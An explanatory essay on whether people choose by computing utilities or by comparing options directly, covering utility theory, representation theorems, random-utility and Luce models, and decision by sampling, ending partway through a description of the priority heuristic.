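# Do people rank options or compute their utility? The evidence from cognitive science

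## Rankings, utilities and the rules that turn them into choices

Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have proposed different accounts of how people choose between options. A person may give each option a number for how good it is and take the option with the highest number. Or they may compare the options directly, perhaps on price and then on quality, without ever forming such a number. They may also just repeat an earlier choice. These accounts often predict the same behaviour. Somebody who buys the cheaper of two similar coffees every morning could be doing any of these things, so researchers study response times, eye movements and brain recordings as well as choices.

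### Rankings and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preference as a relation between options. A person can prefer ham to cheese without judging how good either is on its own. If a person's preferences between pairs are consistent, they form a preference ordering, which ranks options from best to worst and allows ties. The ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than the next.

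Preferences fit together in this way only if they are transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Hayden and Niv (2021) point out in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that someone who follows a simple rule of thumb may violate this condition by consistently preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For example, a flat-hunter who always takes whichever of two flats is better on more criteria can end up with such a cycle. No fixed set of numbers can represent it, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

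When preferences do form a ranking, anyone can attach numbers to it. Suppose a person likes houmous sandwiches least, cheese more and ham most. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 express this, and so do 1, 2 and 500. These numbers are called ordinal utilities. They represent only the ranking, so any other numbers in the same order are equally valid.

Cardinal utilities carry more information than rankings, because the differences between them also have meaning. Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, compare them to temperatures. Readings of 0, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius become 32, 50 and 68 in Fahrenheit. The zero and the size of a degree change, but the middle reading stays halfway between the other two. Similarly, you can multiply all of a person's cardinal utilities by the same positive number, or add the same constant to all of them, without losing information.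 But you can't replace just one of them, such as a 2 with a 500, because that changes the relative sizes of the differences.

### Why gambles need more than a ranking

For a choice among sandwiches the ranking is enough, since the person takes the highest one available. It stops being enough when outcomes are uncertain. The standard treatment of such cases uses expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option with two outcomes, x with probability p and y otherwise, the formula is:

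expected utility = p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y)

Knowing that a person ranks three outcomes as bad, medium and good is not enough to predict how they will choose between medium for certain and a coin flip between bad and good. If their utilities for the three are 0, 1 and 2, the coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as medium, and the person is indifferent. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, the ranking is the same, but the coin flip has an expected utility of 5, compared with 1 for medium, and the person takes the gamble.

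The example also works in reverse, to measure utility. If bad has the value 0 and good has the value 10, we can vary the odds of the gamble until the person finds it exactly as attractive as medium. Medium has a utility of 1 if this happens at a 10% chance of good, and 5 if it happens at 50%. Simple choices between gambles therefore yield a cardinal scale, provided that the person weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

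### From felt utility to ordinal utility and back

Hayden and Niv trace the idea that people consult an inner scale of value to Daniel Bernoulli, who discussed the St Petersburg paradox in 1738. In this game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with every further toss needed. Each possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet people refuse to pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli proposed that the subjective value of money grows more slowly than the amount. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game has the same expected utility as a guaranteed $2. According to Hayden and Niv, however, a utility curve that matches what people do in this game has to flatten so quickly that it fails for their other choices.

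In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras made utility the basis of a theory of prices. They traced the economic value of a good to its marginal utility, the utility of one more unit. *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (Moscati, 2005) recounts that Jevons admitted nobody could measure utility, but still wrote it as a mathematical function of the quantity consumed and assumed that each further unit adds less than the one before. That assumption compares the sizes of differences in utility, which a ranking cannot express.

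Vilfredo Pareto began the move away from measurable utility around 1900. A shopper with a fixed budget buys the highest-ranked bundle of goods that the budget allows, so any utility numbers that preserve the ranking lead to the same purchase. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen argued that economists should drop cardinal utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted to free economics from the psychology of pleasure but still thought of preferences as mental evaluations. Paul Samuelson went further and proposed a theory of demand based only on observed choices. Economists have largely not followed him, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ordinal, psychological reading of preference as dominant in economics and psychology today.

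Historians usually describe this period as a move from cardinal to ordinal utility, but Moscati disputes that it began with cardinal utility. As Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* summarises his argument, measuring something in the classical sense meant finding its numerical ratio to a unit, which is a stricter requirement than modern cardinal utility imposes.

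Cardinal utility returned to economics through the study of gambles. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to build a cardinal utility scale from preferences between lotteries, provided those preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity. Bernoulli had started with the subjective value of money and derived choices from it, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started with preferences and constructed numbers to represent them. A utility of 10 for an outcome therefore reflects which gambles the person would accept, not ten units of pleasure. Samuelson was at first a severe critic of expected utility theory, but it dominated economic work on risky choice from the early 1950s until about 1990 (Moscati, 2016, *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*).

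### Choosing as if, and computing

Two early supporters of expected utility theory, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, claimed only that people choose as if they calculated expected utilities. They did not believe that people do this calculation in their heads. Friedman later compared economic agents to a skilled billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he knew the geometry of the table, although he doesn't need that knowledge to play well. On this reading, the theory describes people's choices and should be judged by how well it predicts them.

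The claim that the brain computes a utility for each option and uses it to choose is different, because it is about mechanism. Economists can leave it aside, but Vlaev and colleagues note that psychologists and neuroscientists cannot, since their job is to find out what representations and processes produce a choice. Hayden and Niv complain that neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, have too often assumed this hypothesis instead of testing it. Their definition of the hypothesis is fairly demanding. Value must be a single quantity that measures an item's worth on a scale common to food, water, leisure and everything else, and it must not depend on the alternatives.

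A person with a stable cycle of preferences is not choosing as if by one fixed set of utilities, whatever goes on in the brain. Orderly choices, however, are weak evidence that the brain computes utilities. Vlaev and colleagues give the example of a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier of two items without measuring the weight of either. Its results are transitive, so an observer could use them to rank every item in a shop. Disorderly choices don't rule out computed values either, because a brain could compute values with some random error and then act on them.

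### Three classes of theory

Vlaev and colleagues sort theories of choice by whether they involve values and, if so, whether the values depend on the other options.

In theories with stable values, the worth of an option does not depend on what else is on offer. A person who prefers a banana to a sandwich still prefers it when apples and crisps are added. Tastes may change with the person's own state, so someone who has just eaten a cheese sandwich may want cake more than a second sandwich. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both belong to this class. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to account for choices that break the rules of expected utility. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often the status quo, and give probabilities more or less weight than they should. The value of a gamble still does not depend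 on the other gambles available.

Other theories keep values but let them depend on context. In regret theory, a person adjusts the value of an outcome for the regret they expect to feel on learning what a different gamble would have paid. In some models of income, satisfaction with a salary depends on where it ranks among other people's salaries. When values depend on context in this way, a new option can change how a person ranks two old ones. Hayden and Niv warn that this flexibility can make the theory circular. If a researcher may suppose that an option's value shifts with every recent event, any choice is consistent with some value, and the word "value" adds nothing to a list of the events. A theory of this kind avoids the problem to the extent that it specifies in advance how context affects value. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory does so by deriving an item's subjective value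 from its position between the lowest and highest items present and its rank among them.

The remaining theories involve comparison without values, as in the pan balance. In one, elimination by aspects, a person takes one attribute at a time, such as price or delay, and discards the options that fall short on it until one is left. In another, decision by sampling, a person counts how often each option wins simple comparisons with examples from memory. Choices made in these ways can still look stable, because people whose surroundings stay the same keep making the same comparisons. Vlaev and colleagues therefore do not accept apparent stability as evidence against these theories.

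Much of the debate is between a value-first account, in which the brain computes a value for each option and then compares the values, and a comparison-only account, in which it compares options or their attributes without computing a value for any option. Some theories, such as decision field theory, are hard to place. In that theory, a person's attention wanders from attribute to attribute, and differences between the options build up until one option is far enough ahead. Attributes have values on a scale, but the person never adds them up into a value for a whole option. Vlaev and colleagues put the theory among those with context-dependent values because of the attribute scales, but it is closer to the comparison-only account on whether options have values.

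### Learned values and policies

The theories so far concern what a person does with options whose features are in view. Many choices depend instead on what happened last time. Reinforcement learning, a framework that computer scientists and psychologists share, describes how a person, an animal or a program can learn from reward. One common version relies on a cached value, a stored estimate of how much reward an action brings. After each attempt the learner works out the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected, and moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards the result:

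new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose the stored value of pressing a button is 0.5, a press brings a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and adding a tenth of that, 0.05, raises the stored value to 0.55. If the next press brings nothing, the error is −0.55 and the value falls to 0.495. The learner does not have to remember individual presses, because this one number summarises them. But if the reward loses its appeal overnight, the stored value does not change until the learner has new experience.

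The word "value" has a second meaning in this field. Hayden and Niv distinguish the worth of a single reward, which is close to what economists mean by utility, from the sum of all future rewards a learner expects after an action or in a situation. Adding rewards requires a common scale, but the worth of each reward can still change from one setting to another.

A learner also needs a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as an 80% chance of taking the lift and a 20% chance of taking the stairs on arriving at work. One way to get a policy is to store a value for every action and favour the highest. Another is to adjust the policy directly, so that actions become more likely after a better result than expected and less likely after a worse one. Hayden and Niv illustrate the difference with four actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner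 that adjusts its policy directly may end up always choosing the third action, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then earns as much juice as possible, but nobody could recover the amounts of juice, or even the ranking, from those weights, because the fourth action has the same weight as the first even though it is as good as the third.

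## What choices can reveal about the numbers behind them

People's choices, like the policy weights in the juice example, may not reveal any values behind them. Economists and mathematicians have proved representation theorems, which state what pattern preferences must have for numbers of a given kind to describe them, and how freely those numbers can be chosen. These theorems limit what anyone can learn from a choice experiment, however many choices it includes.

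### When a ranking has numbers

When there are finitely many options, numbers can represent a person's preferences exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. One suitable number for each option is the count of options that the person ranks below it.

These two conditions don't guarantee that a utility function exists when options vary continuously. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a continuous utility function exists if preferences over bundles of goods are also continuous, meaning that a small enough change to two bundles never reverses a strict preference between them.

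The standard example of a ranking that no utility function can represent is a lexicographic preference, in which one attribute has absolute priority. For example, a car buyer might always take the safer of two cars and choose the cheaper one only if they are equally safe. Suppose that safety and price can take any value on a continuous scale, and that there is a cheap car and an expensive car at each level of safety. A utility function would have to give the cheap car a higher number than the expensive one, and there is always a fraction between two different numbers. The intervals between these pairs of numbers can't overlap, because both cars at a higher safety level must have higher numbers than both cars at a lower one. Each safety level therefore needs its own fraction, which is impossible because a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions.

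Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, states that a complete and transitive ranking has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of reference options such that, whenever the person prefers A to B, at least one reference option ranks between A and B or ties with one of them. In *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (1989), Varma complains that finance textbooks had treated completeness and transitivity as sufficient.

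The exception disappears in practice because every experiment uses a finite number of options. If safety is rated from one to five stars and prices are whole dollars below 100,000, then the formula 100,000 × stars − price reproduces every choice the car buyer makes. A utility function can therefore fit a person's choices perfectly even if that person compares one attribute at a time and never combines them.

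### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns lotteries, which are options that yield known outcomes with known probabilities. The first two of its four axioms, completeness and transitivity, are the same as before but apply to lotteries. The third, continuity, states that if a person prefers Rome to Leeds and Leeds to staying at home, then at some odds a gamble between Rome and home is exactly as good as Leeds. A person violates this axiom if no prize would make them accept even the smallest chance of a particular outcome.

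The fourth condition, independence, requires that a person who prefers tea to coffee also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. The argument for it is that if the coin lands on water, the choice made no difference, and otherwise the person gets the drink they like better.

Continuity guarantees that we can measure utilities with gambles, as described earlier. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the utility of any other outcome is its matching gamble's chance of the best outcome. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. A coin flip between outcomes with utilities of 0.6 and 0.2 then becomes a 40% chance of the best outcome, and 0.4 is also its expected utility. The person prefers the lottery with the higher resulting chance of the best outcome. Only the choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, so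 the utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit.

Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the scale is unique only if we keep the expected utility formula. In the earlier example, bad, medium and good have utilities of 0, 1 and 10. We could replace each utility u with e^u, which gives about 1, 2.7 and 22,026, and score a coin flip by its geometric mean, the square root of the product of its two numbers, instead of the average. The coin flip between bad and good would then score about 148, compared with 2.7 for medium, so the person would still take the gamble. With a similar rule for other odds, the ranking of all lotteries stays the same. We could not tell from choices alone which set of numbers a brain was using, if it used either.

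### Strength of preference or attitude to risk

Economists have long disagreed about whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measure how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. Suppose a person holds a ticket for a coin flip that pays $0 or $50, and we offer to raise one of the two payoffs by $50. Raising the $0 gives them $50 for certain, while raising the $50 leaves a coin flip between $0 and $100. The two sides are equally likely, so it seems natural to say that the person will pick the improvement that matters more to them. If they take the certain $50, expected utility theory implies that u(50) − u(0) is greater than u(100) − u(50). Many economists took such comparisons of utility differences to represent strength of preference. The philosopher Patrick Suppes and two colleagues wrote in 1955 that axioms of this kind suggest fairly simple ways to test degrees of preference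 through behaviour.

Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that the axioms don't mention strength of preference, so nothing derived from them has to measure it. The person with the ticket may value the first $50 more than the second, or may value every dollar equally and dislike uncertainty. Both explanations fit the same choices. *Expected utility* (2002) quotes a similar warning from Savage in 1954 against confusing von Neumann-Morgenstern utility with the older idea of utility in riskless situations.

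Luce and Raiffa are right about what choices between gambles can establish, though for some people the utility scale inferred from those choices may still match a scale of strength of preference. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, work out the conditions under which the two scales match. Checking those conditions requires a measure of strength of preference that doesn't involve risk.

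Suppes and Winet (1955), in *Axiomatization of Utility*, proposed a way to compare differences in utility through choices. In their example, a housewife owns a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which trade brings the greater gain in utility, and with a series of such trades an experimenter can compare every difference with every other. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most promising of the methods Suppes explored, because it uses actual choices and its axioms are directly about differences in preference. But people don't voluntarily trade for something worse, so an experimenter would have to force some trades or infer the size of a loss from the matching gain. In 1965 Luce and Suppes knew of no experiment that had used the method.

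When there are few options, even a complete ranking of the differences in utility between them may fit more than one set of utilities. *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020) gives the example of three options with utilities of 10, 6 and 0. Changing the 6 to a 7 keeps all the differences in the same order.

Another way to get a scale without risk is to choose a unit. Suppose adding the same sum of money to any two options never changes which one a person prefers. If B plus $30 is as good as A, we can say A is worth 30 units more than B. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, generalise this from money to other units and prove that a suitable unit fixes a person's utilities up to an added constant. However, the observer picks the unit, and a different suitable unit can give the same preferences a different scale. Caradonna and Raines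 do not claim that the numbers reflect what people feel.

In 1960 Debreu returned to the subject in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, where he derived cardinal utility from choices between gambles, from choices among options with several independent attributes, and from how often people choose one option over another. To illustrate the second, suppose a person ranks flats by size, light and distance from work, and their trade-off between any two of these never depends on the third. Their ranking shows how much extra light makes up for a given loss of space. If a flat's utility is the sum of the utilities of its attributes, such trade-offs determine a cardinal scale. The use of choice frequencies has had more influence on psychology.

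### Utilities from noisy choices

People who face the same pair of options twice often choose differently the second time. Many models of such behaviour use the rule

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

where P is the probability of choosing A, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the utilities are equal. The most common version uses the logistic curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

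Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and it is the two-option case of the Luce rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Under the Luce rule, each option has a positive weight v, equal to e^u, and a person chooses it with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the menu.

Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The logistic model predicts that they will choose A over C 88% of the time. The odds of A over B and of B over C are each 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. Adding utility differences multiplies the odds in this model, so the odds of A over C are about 7.3 to 1. A model with normally distributed noise predicts 89%, because 73% corresponds to a difference of 0.61 standard deviations, and the difference between A and C is twice that. A person with a fixed ranking who slips 27% of the time, whatever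 the options, would choose A over C only 73% of the time.

A hundred choices between A and C would usually be enough to distinguish 73% from 88%. Distinguishing 88% from 89% is much harder, because even if we knew the first two percentages exactly, we would need about 4,000 choices to bring the standard error down to half a percentage point. Experiments with a few similar options can therefore rule out a constant error rate with far fewer choices than they need to identify the curve F, and the utilities we infer depend on which curve we assume.

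*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) treats utility differences in the logistic model as measures of how intensely a person prefers one option and how easy the comparison is. Baccelli and Mongin reject the claim that they measure intensity, partly because of a counterexample that Savage sent to Luce. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, or between the pony and a better bicycle. But he always takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one, because the two are easy to compare. If he takes the pony over the ordinary bicycle 52% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 52% of the time, the logistic model predicts that he will take the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 54% of the time.

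### The same frequencies from changing rankings

If a person does choose A over C 88% of the time, a fixed ranking with a constant error rate fails and the logistic model succeeds. This still doesn't prove that the person has utilities. Someone whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can produce the same frequencies, for example with these shares:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of occasions |
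|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48% |
| A, C, B | 18% |
| B, A, C | 22% |
| B, C, A | 3% |
| C, A, B | 7% |
| C, B, A | 2% |

A ranks above B on 73% of occasions (48 + 18 + 7), B above C on 73% (48 + 22 + 3), and A above C on 88% (48 + 18 + 22). When all three options are available, the person chooses A 66% of the time, B 25% and C 9%, as the Luce rule predicts.

The same holds for every random utility model, in which a person's utilities vary randomly and they choose the option with the highest utility at that moment. Each set of utilities ranks the options, and the choice depends only on that ranking. We can therefore find each ranking's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the sets of utilities that produce it. We can also turn any ranking into utilities by giving each option a utility equal to the number of options ranked below it. So for a finite set of options, leaving out exact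 ties, every random utility model predicts exactly the same choices as some probability distribution over rankings, and vice versa. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) credits this result to Block and Marschak in 1960.

Some patterns of choice fit neither. In the example, the person chooses A from A and B 73% of the time and from all three options 66% of the time. The difference of 7 percentage points is the share of occasions on which the ranking is C, A, B, because only then does A beat B and lose to C. If adding C had made A more popular, this share would have to be negative, which is impossible. The condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing another is called regularity. For larger sets, similar sums and differences of choice probabilities, called Block-Marschak polynomials, must not be negative either. *Random Utility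 with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) gives the general formula for an option x in a menu D:

K(D, x) = Σ (−1)^|E∖D| × P(x from E)

The sum covers every menu E that contains all of D, and |E∖D| is the number of options in E but not in D. Block and Marschak showed that these values can't be negative in a random utility model. Falmagne proved in 1978 that the condition is also sufficient, as *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) recounts. When the test rejects random utilities, it also rejects random rankings.

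*Attention Overload* (2021) notes that choice data often can't identify the distribution of rankings either. Suppose one person ranks four options A, B, C, D half the time and B, A, D, C the other half. Another person splits their time equally between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The two people are equally likely to choose any given option from any menu, although they never use the same ranking.

Random rankings are much more flexible than the logistic model. With 73% for A over B and 73% for B over C, they allow any figure from 46% to 100% for A over C. If a logistic model correctly predicted 88%, and then did equally well on many new pairs, it would be a better summary of the person's choices, because it uses one number per option and its predictions could more easily be wrong. But its success would show only that a utility scale describes the choices compactly. The choices of Savage's boy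 require the flexibility of random rankings. We can reproduce them with three rankings, two of which apply 48% of the time each. The pony comes first in one of these two and last in the other, and the better bicycle beats the ordinary one in all three.

### Just-noticeable differences

Luce had earlier, in 1956, described another way in which choices can carry cardinal information. People can't detect very small differences. In his model, as *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) sets it out, a person prefers A to B only if

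u(A) > u(B) + δ

where δ is the just-noticeable difference. Preferences that follow this rule form a semiorder. Suppose three cups of coffee have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and δ is 1. The person notices no difference between the first and second cups, or between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. Strict preference is still transitive, but indifference isn't, so a semiorder is not always a ranking with ties.

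We can stretch the numbers behind an ordinary ranking in any way that keeps their order, but a semiorder restricts them further. If we change the 1.2 to 0.9, the order of the cups stays the same, but the model no longer predicts a preference for the third cup over the first. The threshold acts as a unit of measurement, since the data show which differences exceed it. With only three cups, many other sets of numbers are possible, and 0, 0.9 and 1.5 would fit as well as the originals. With many closely spaced options, the numbers can vary less. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) quotes Gilboa and Lapson's 1995 conclusion that such judgements fix the utility function almost uniquely, even if we don't ask people how strong their preferences are.

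Caliari and Petri combine thresholds with the Luce rule. In their model, a person first keeps every option whose utility is close enough to the best on the menu, then picks one of those at random, with probabilities that depend on their weights. Suppose the threshold is 1, all options have nearly equal weights, and the menu contains X, Y and Z, with utilities of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9. The person keeps all three and picks X about a third of the time. Now add W, with a utility of 2.2. Y and Z are more than 1 below W, so the person discards them and picks X about half the time. Adding an option has made X more likely to be chosen, which violates regularity, so no distribution over rankings can reproduce these choices.

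The result depends on the weights. If Z, Y, X and W have weights of 2, 4, 8 and 16, then adding W lowers X's share from 57% to 33%, and regularity holds. Caliari and Petri prove that a person who keeps only the top of a single ranking, ties included, before choosing at random satisfies regularity whatever the weights are. For people with thresholds, the spacing of the numbers can therefore have observable consequences.

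This is more than a ranking can provide, but it still doesn't show that anyone computes a utility. A rusty pan balance, which tips only when one side is heavier by more than a certain amount, also produces a semiorder. An observer could use its results to estimate how much the items' weights differ, even though the balance never weighs an item alone.

### What other data would have to add

More choices of the same kind would not settle the matter. Researchers can ask people to pick the worst option as well as the best, or to rank a whole menu. Reported rankings can distinguish the two people in the four-option example, but they don't show whether people used values to produce them. Suppes and Winet saw little reason to be ashamed of asking people directly how they compare differences, and such reports could help separate strength of preference from attitude to risk. However, a person asked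 for a rating may work one out only because of the question.

To support the value-first account, researchers would need evidence of a quantity that belongs to a single option, can be measured before the person compares that option with another, and stays the same when the alternatives change. They would also need to show that changing this quantity changes the choice, since a brain could register how good something is without using that information to decide. To support the comparison-only account, they would need to show that people's decisions follow differences between options or attributes, and that no value for a whole option contributes to those decisions.

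A pan balance tips slowly when the weights are nearly equal, even though it computes no numbers, so slow decisions between similar options don't by themselves show that people compute utility. Response times are informative when the two accounts predict different times for the same choice frequencies. To identify habit, researchers have to separate what a person values now from what that person has done before. For example, they can make a familiar reward unwanted and see whether the person still works for it.

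## Models that choose by comparing options directly

If one flat is cheaper and another is more spacious, comparing them on price and size doesn't settle which to choose. A theory in which people choose without assigning a value to each option therefore has to specify which comparisons they make and how they combine the results. Psychologists have written several such theories as step-by-step procedures that are precise enough to test.

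### Value as a rank in memory

*Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006) proposed that people judge an amount of money by comparing it with a few other amounts that come to mind. Each comparison shows only whether the amount is larger or smaller, not by how much. The amount's subjective value is the proportion of these comparisons in which it is larger. The idea comes from research on perception, which found that people are good at telling which of two tones is louder but bad at judging the loudness of one tone alone.

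Suppose a person remembers payments of £5, £10, £15, £20, £30, £40, £80 and £200. A payment of £25 is larger than four of these eight, so its subjective value is 0.5. £50 is larger than six, which gives it a value of 0.75, and £100 is larger than seven, which gives it 0.875. The first £25 adds 0.5, the next £25 adds 0.25, and the £50 after that adds only 0.125. Bernoulli assumed diminishing returns like these, but here they appear because the person remembers more small payments than large ones. If most of the remembered payments were between £80 and £100, the curve would be steepest there instead.

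To find out which amounts people usually encounter, Stewart and colleagues obtained a year's data on payments into and out of current accounts at a large UK bank. Small payments were far more common than large ones, so the rank of an incoming payment rises more slowly as the amount grows. Stewart (2009), in a review also called *Decision by sampling*, estimates that subjective value rises roughly as the amount to the power 0.47. Earlier researchers obtained powers between 0.43 and 0.54, for example by asking people how much money would make them twice as happy as a given sum.

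The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate drops to 0.11 when Stewart includes the largest payments. He attributes the drop to the simplifying assumption that people sample their memories at random. Somebody considering the price of a house probably thinks of other large sums, not the price of a coffee. This is plausible, but unless the theory specifies which sums come to mind, it could fit almost any curve.

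The bank data could also explain why losses seem to matter more to people than equal gains. People tend to receive income in a few large payments and spend it in many small ones, so a small loss ranks higher among losses than an equal gain does among gains.

For probabilities, Stewart and colleagues asked 40 people to translate 71 phrases, such as "never" and "good chance", into numbers, and counted how often each phrase occurs in a 100-million-word collection of English. Phrases for impossible or certain events were much more common than those for intermediate chances. The resulting curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flat in the middle, as in prospect theory, where people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

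### From ranks to a choice

Neil Stewart and Keith Simpson extended the theory in 2008 to choices between gambles. As Stewart describes it, a person repeats these steps:

1. Pick one attribute of one gamble at random, such as gamble A's prize of £4,000.
2. Bring to mind another amount, either from the gambles on offer or from memory, such as £2,000.
3. Check which is better.
4. If A's prize is better, add one point to A's tally.
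5. If one gamble is ahead by a fixed number of points, choose it. Otherwise, start again.

The person treats probabilities in the same way, except that a high probability of a bad outcome counts against a gamble.

We can work out how often this procedure selects each gamble. Let v(A) be the proportion of comparisons that A's attributes win, v(B) the same for B, and T the lead needed to stop. Then

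P(A over B) = v(A)^T / (v(A)^T + v(B)^T)

If A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 40% of its comparisons, and the required lead is three points, the person chooses A 77% of the time. This follows the Luce rule with each option weighted by v^T, where v is the share of comparisons it wins and T is the required lead. If the remembered examples stay the same and the gambles on offer have little influence, researchers can't use choice frequencies alone to distinguish this procedure from one that computes stable utilities.

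Stewart and Simpson tested the model on problems that Kahneman and Tversky had used against expected utility theory. In one, 80% of participants preferred £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000. When both probabilities were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. No single set of utilities allows both preferences, because dividing both probabilities by four also divides both expected utilities by four.

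The model predicted the majority's choice in all 16 problems and accounted for 87% of the variation in choice shares, without any parameters fitted to the data. Stewart's explanation is that adding up advantages and disadvantages often gives nearly the same answer as a more elaborate weighted formula. But this similarity makes the 16 problems a weak test of whether people add up comparisons or multiply utilities by probabilities. In 2009 he knew of no study that had compared the two methods on choices between pairs of gambles.

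In decision by sampling, each whole option gets a number, its tally, and the person chooses the option with the higher tally. Vlaev and colleagues nevertheless class it as a theory without values. Unlike value as Hayden and Niv define it, the tally changes with the alternatives and with what the person happens to remember.

### Changing the surrounding amounts

If subjective value is a rank, changing the other amounts in view should change it. In one experiment, people chose the sum of money they considered worth as much as a 50% chance of £200. The most popular answer was £60 when the list offered £40, £50, £60 and £70, and £100 when it offered £90, £100, £110 and £120. Someone who had a fixed valuation of the gamble and picked the nearest sum could not give both answers, because they would choose £60 only if they valued it below £65, and £100 only if they valued it above £95.

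Psychologists call this effect prospect relativity ("prospect" is their word for a gamble). Stewart reports that people chose sums near the middle of the list even when this cost them money. *Relativistic financial decisions* reports a similar effect in choices about retirement savings and investment risk.

Prospect relativity is hard to reconcile with people having a precise and stable value for each gamble, but easier if their sense of its value is vague. People who are unsure what a gamble is worth may reasonably use the other options in the list as a hint. Vlaev and colleagues describe a model in which the brain has an absolute but noisy scale of value and uses the other options to improve its estimates.

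In a related experiment, people chose among gambles instead of valuing them. One group's five options ranged from a 50% chance of £50 to a 70% chance of £30. Another group saw the same gambles with every probability raised by 25 percentage points and every prize cut by £25, so their options ranged from a 75% chance of £25 to a 95% chance of £5. The changes kept the probabilities and prizes in the same rank order, and both groups spread their choices in a similar way. Under expected utility theory, people cautious enough to make the second group's choices should mostly have chosen the safest gamble in the first set.

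Researchers have also tried to change the utility curve. Stewart describes an experiment in which some participants chose between gambles with prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, and others between gambles with prizes of £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. In the first set, £200 is larger than four of the other five amounts, while in the second, £310 is larger than only one. When the experimenters inferred utilities from the choices, the first group's curve rose quickly and then flattened, close to the curve predicted from each prize's rank within the set. The second group's curve was straighter than the ranks predicted. Stewart suggests that these participants also compared the prizes with amounts from everyday life, most of which are small.

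In *On the origin of utility, weighting, and discounting functions*, Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015) found that varying amounts, probabilities and delays changed the shapes of the utility, weighting and discounting curves, respectively. They concluded that amounts, probabilities and delays have no stable subjective equivalents.

Stewart later joined economists and psychologists, some of them sceptical, to re-examine this result. In *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019), they reproduced the changes in the fitted curves. But they also found such changes in experiments where decision by sampling predicts none, and they found no sign of the effect when they compared choices directly, without fitting a model.

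Their simulations suggested another explanation. If people don't combine amounts and probabilities exactly as the fitted formula assumes, the fitting procedure bends the utility curve to compensate, and how it bends depends on which gambles the experimenter included. A change in the curve's shape is therefore poor evidence that people have changed how they value money.

This criticism doesn't affect experiments that compare answers to an identical question. In one that Stewart describes, everyone chose between a 30% chance of 100 points (worth about £1) and a 40% chance of 75 points. One group had first made eight choices with probabilities from 10% to 60% and prizes from 75 to 100 points. For them, 30% and 40% were neighbouring values while 75 and 100 were the extremes, and most chose the gamble with the larger prize. Most of another group, which had seen probabilities from 30% to 40% and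 prizes from 25 to 150 points, chose the gamble with the higher probability.

The recent choices clearly mattered, but ranks may not be the reason. For the first group, 25 points was the entire range of prizes, while for the second it was a fifth of the range. Parducci's range-frequency theory, which combines range and rank, predicts the same reversal. Stewart also reports a survey of British employees in which satisfaction with pay depended on both a salary's rank within the company and its position between the lowest and highest salaries there. Stewart and colleagues argue that range effects could come from examples in long-term memory. If those examples are evenly spread, the number below a given amount increases steadily with the amount, as a measurement of its size would.

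### Taking attributes in order

People may not need a sample from memory if they consider one attribute at a time and stop as soon as one is decisive. Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a procedure of this kind, the priority heuristic, in 2006. To choose between two gambles that each have two possible gains, a person would proceed as follows:

1. Compare the smaller gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble whose smaller gain is higher.
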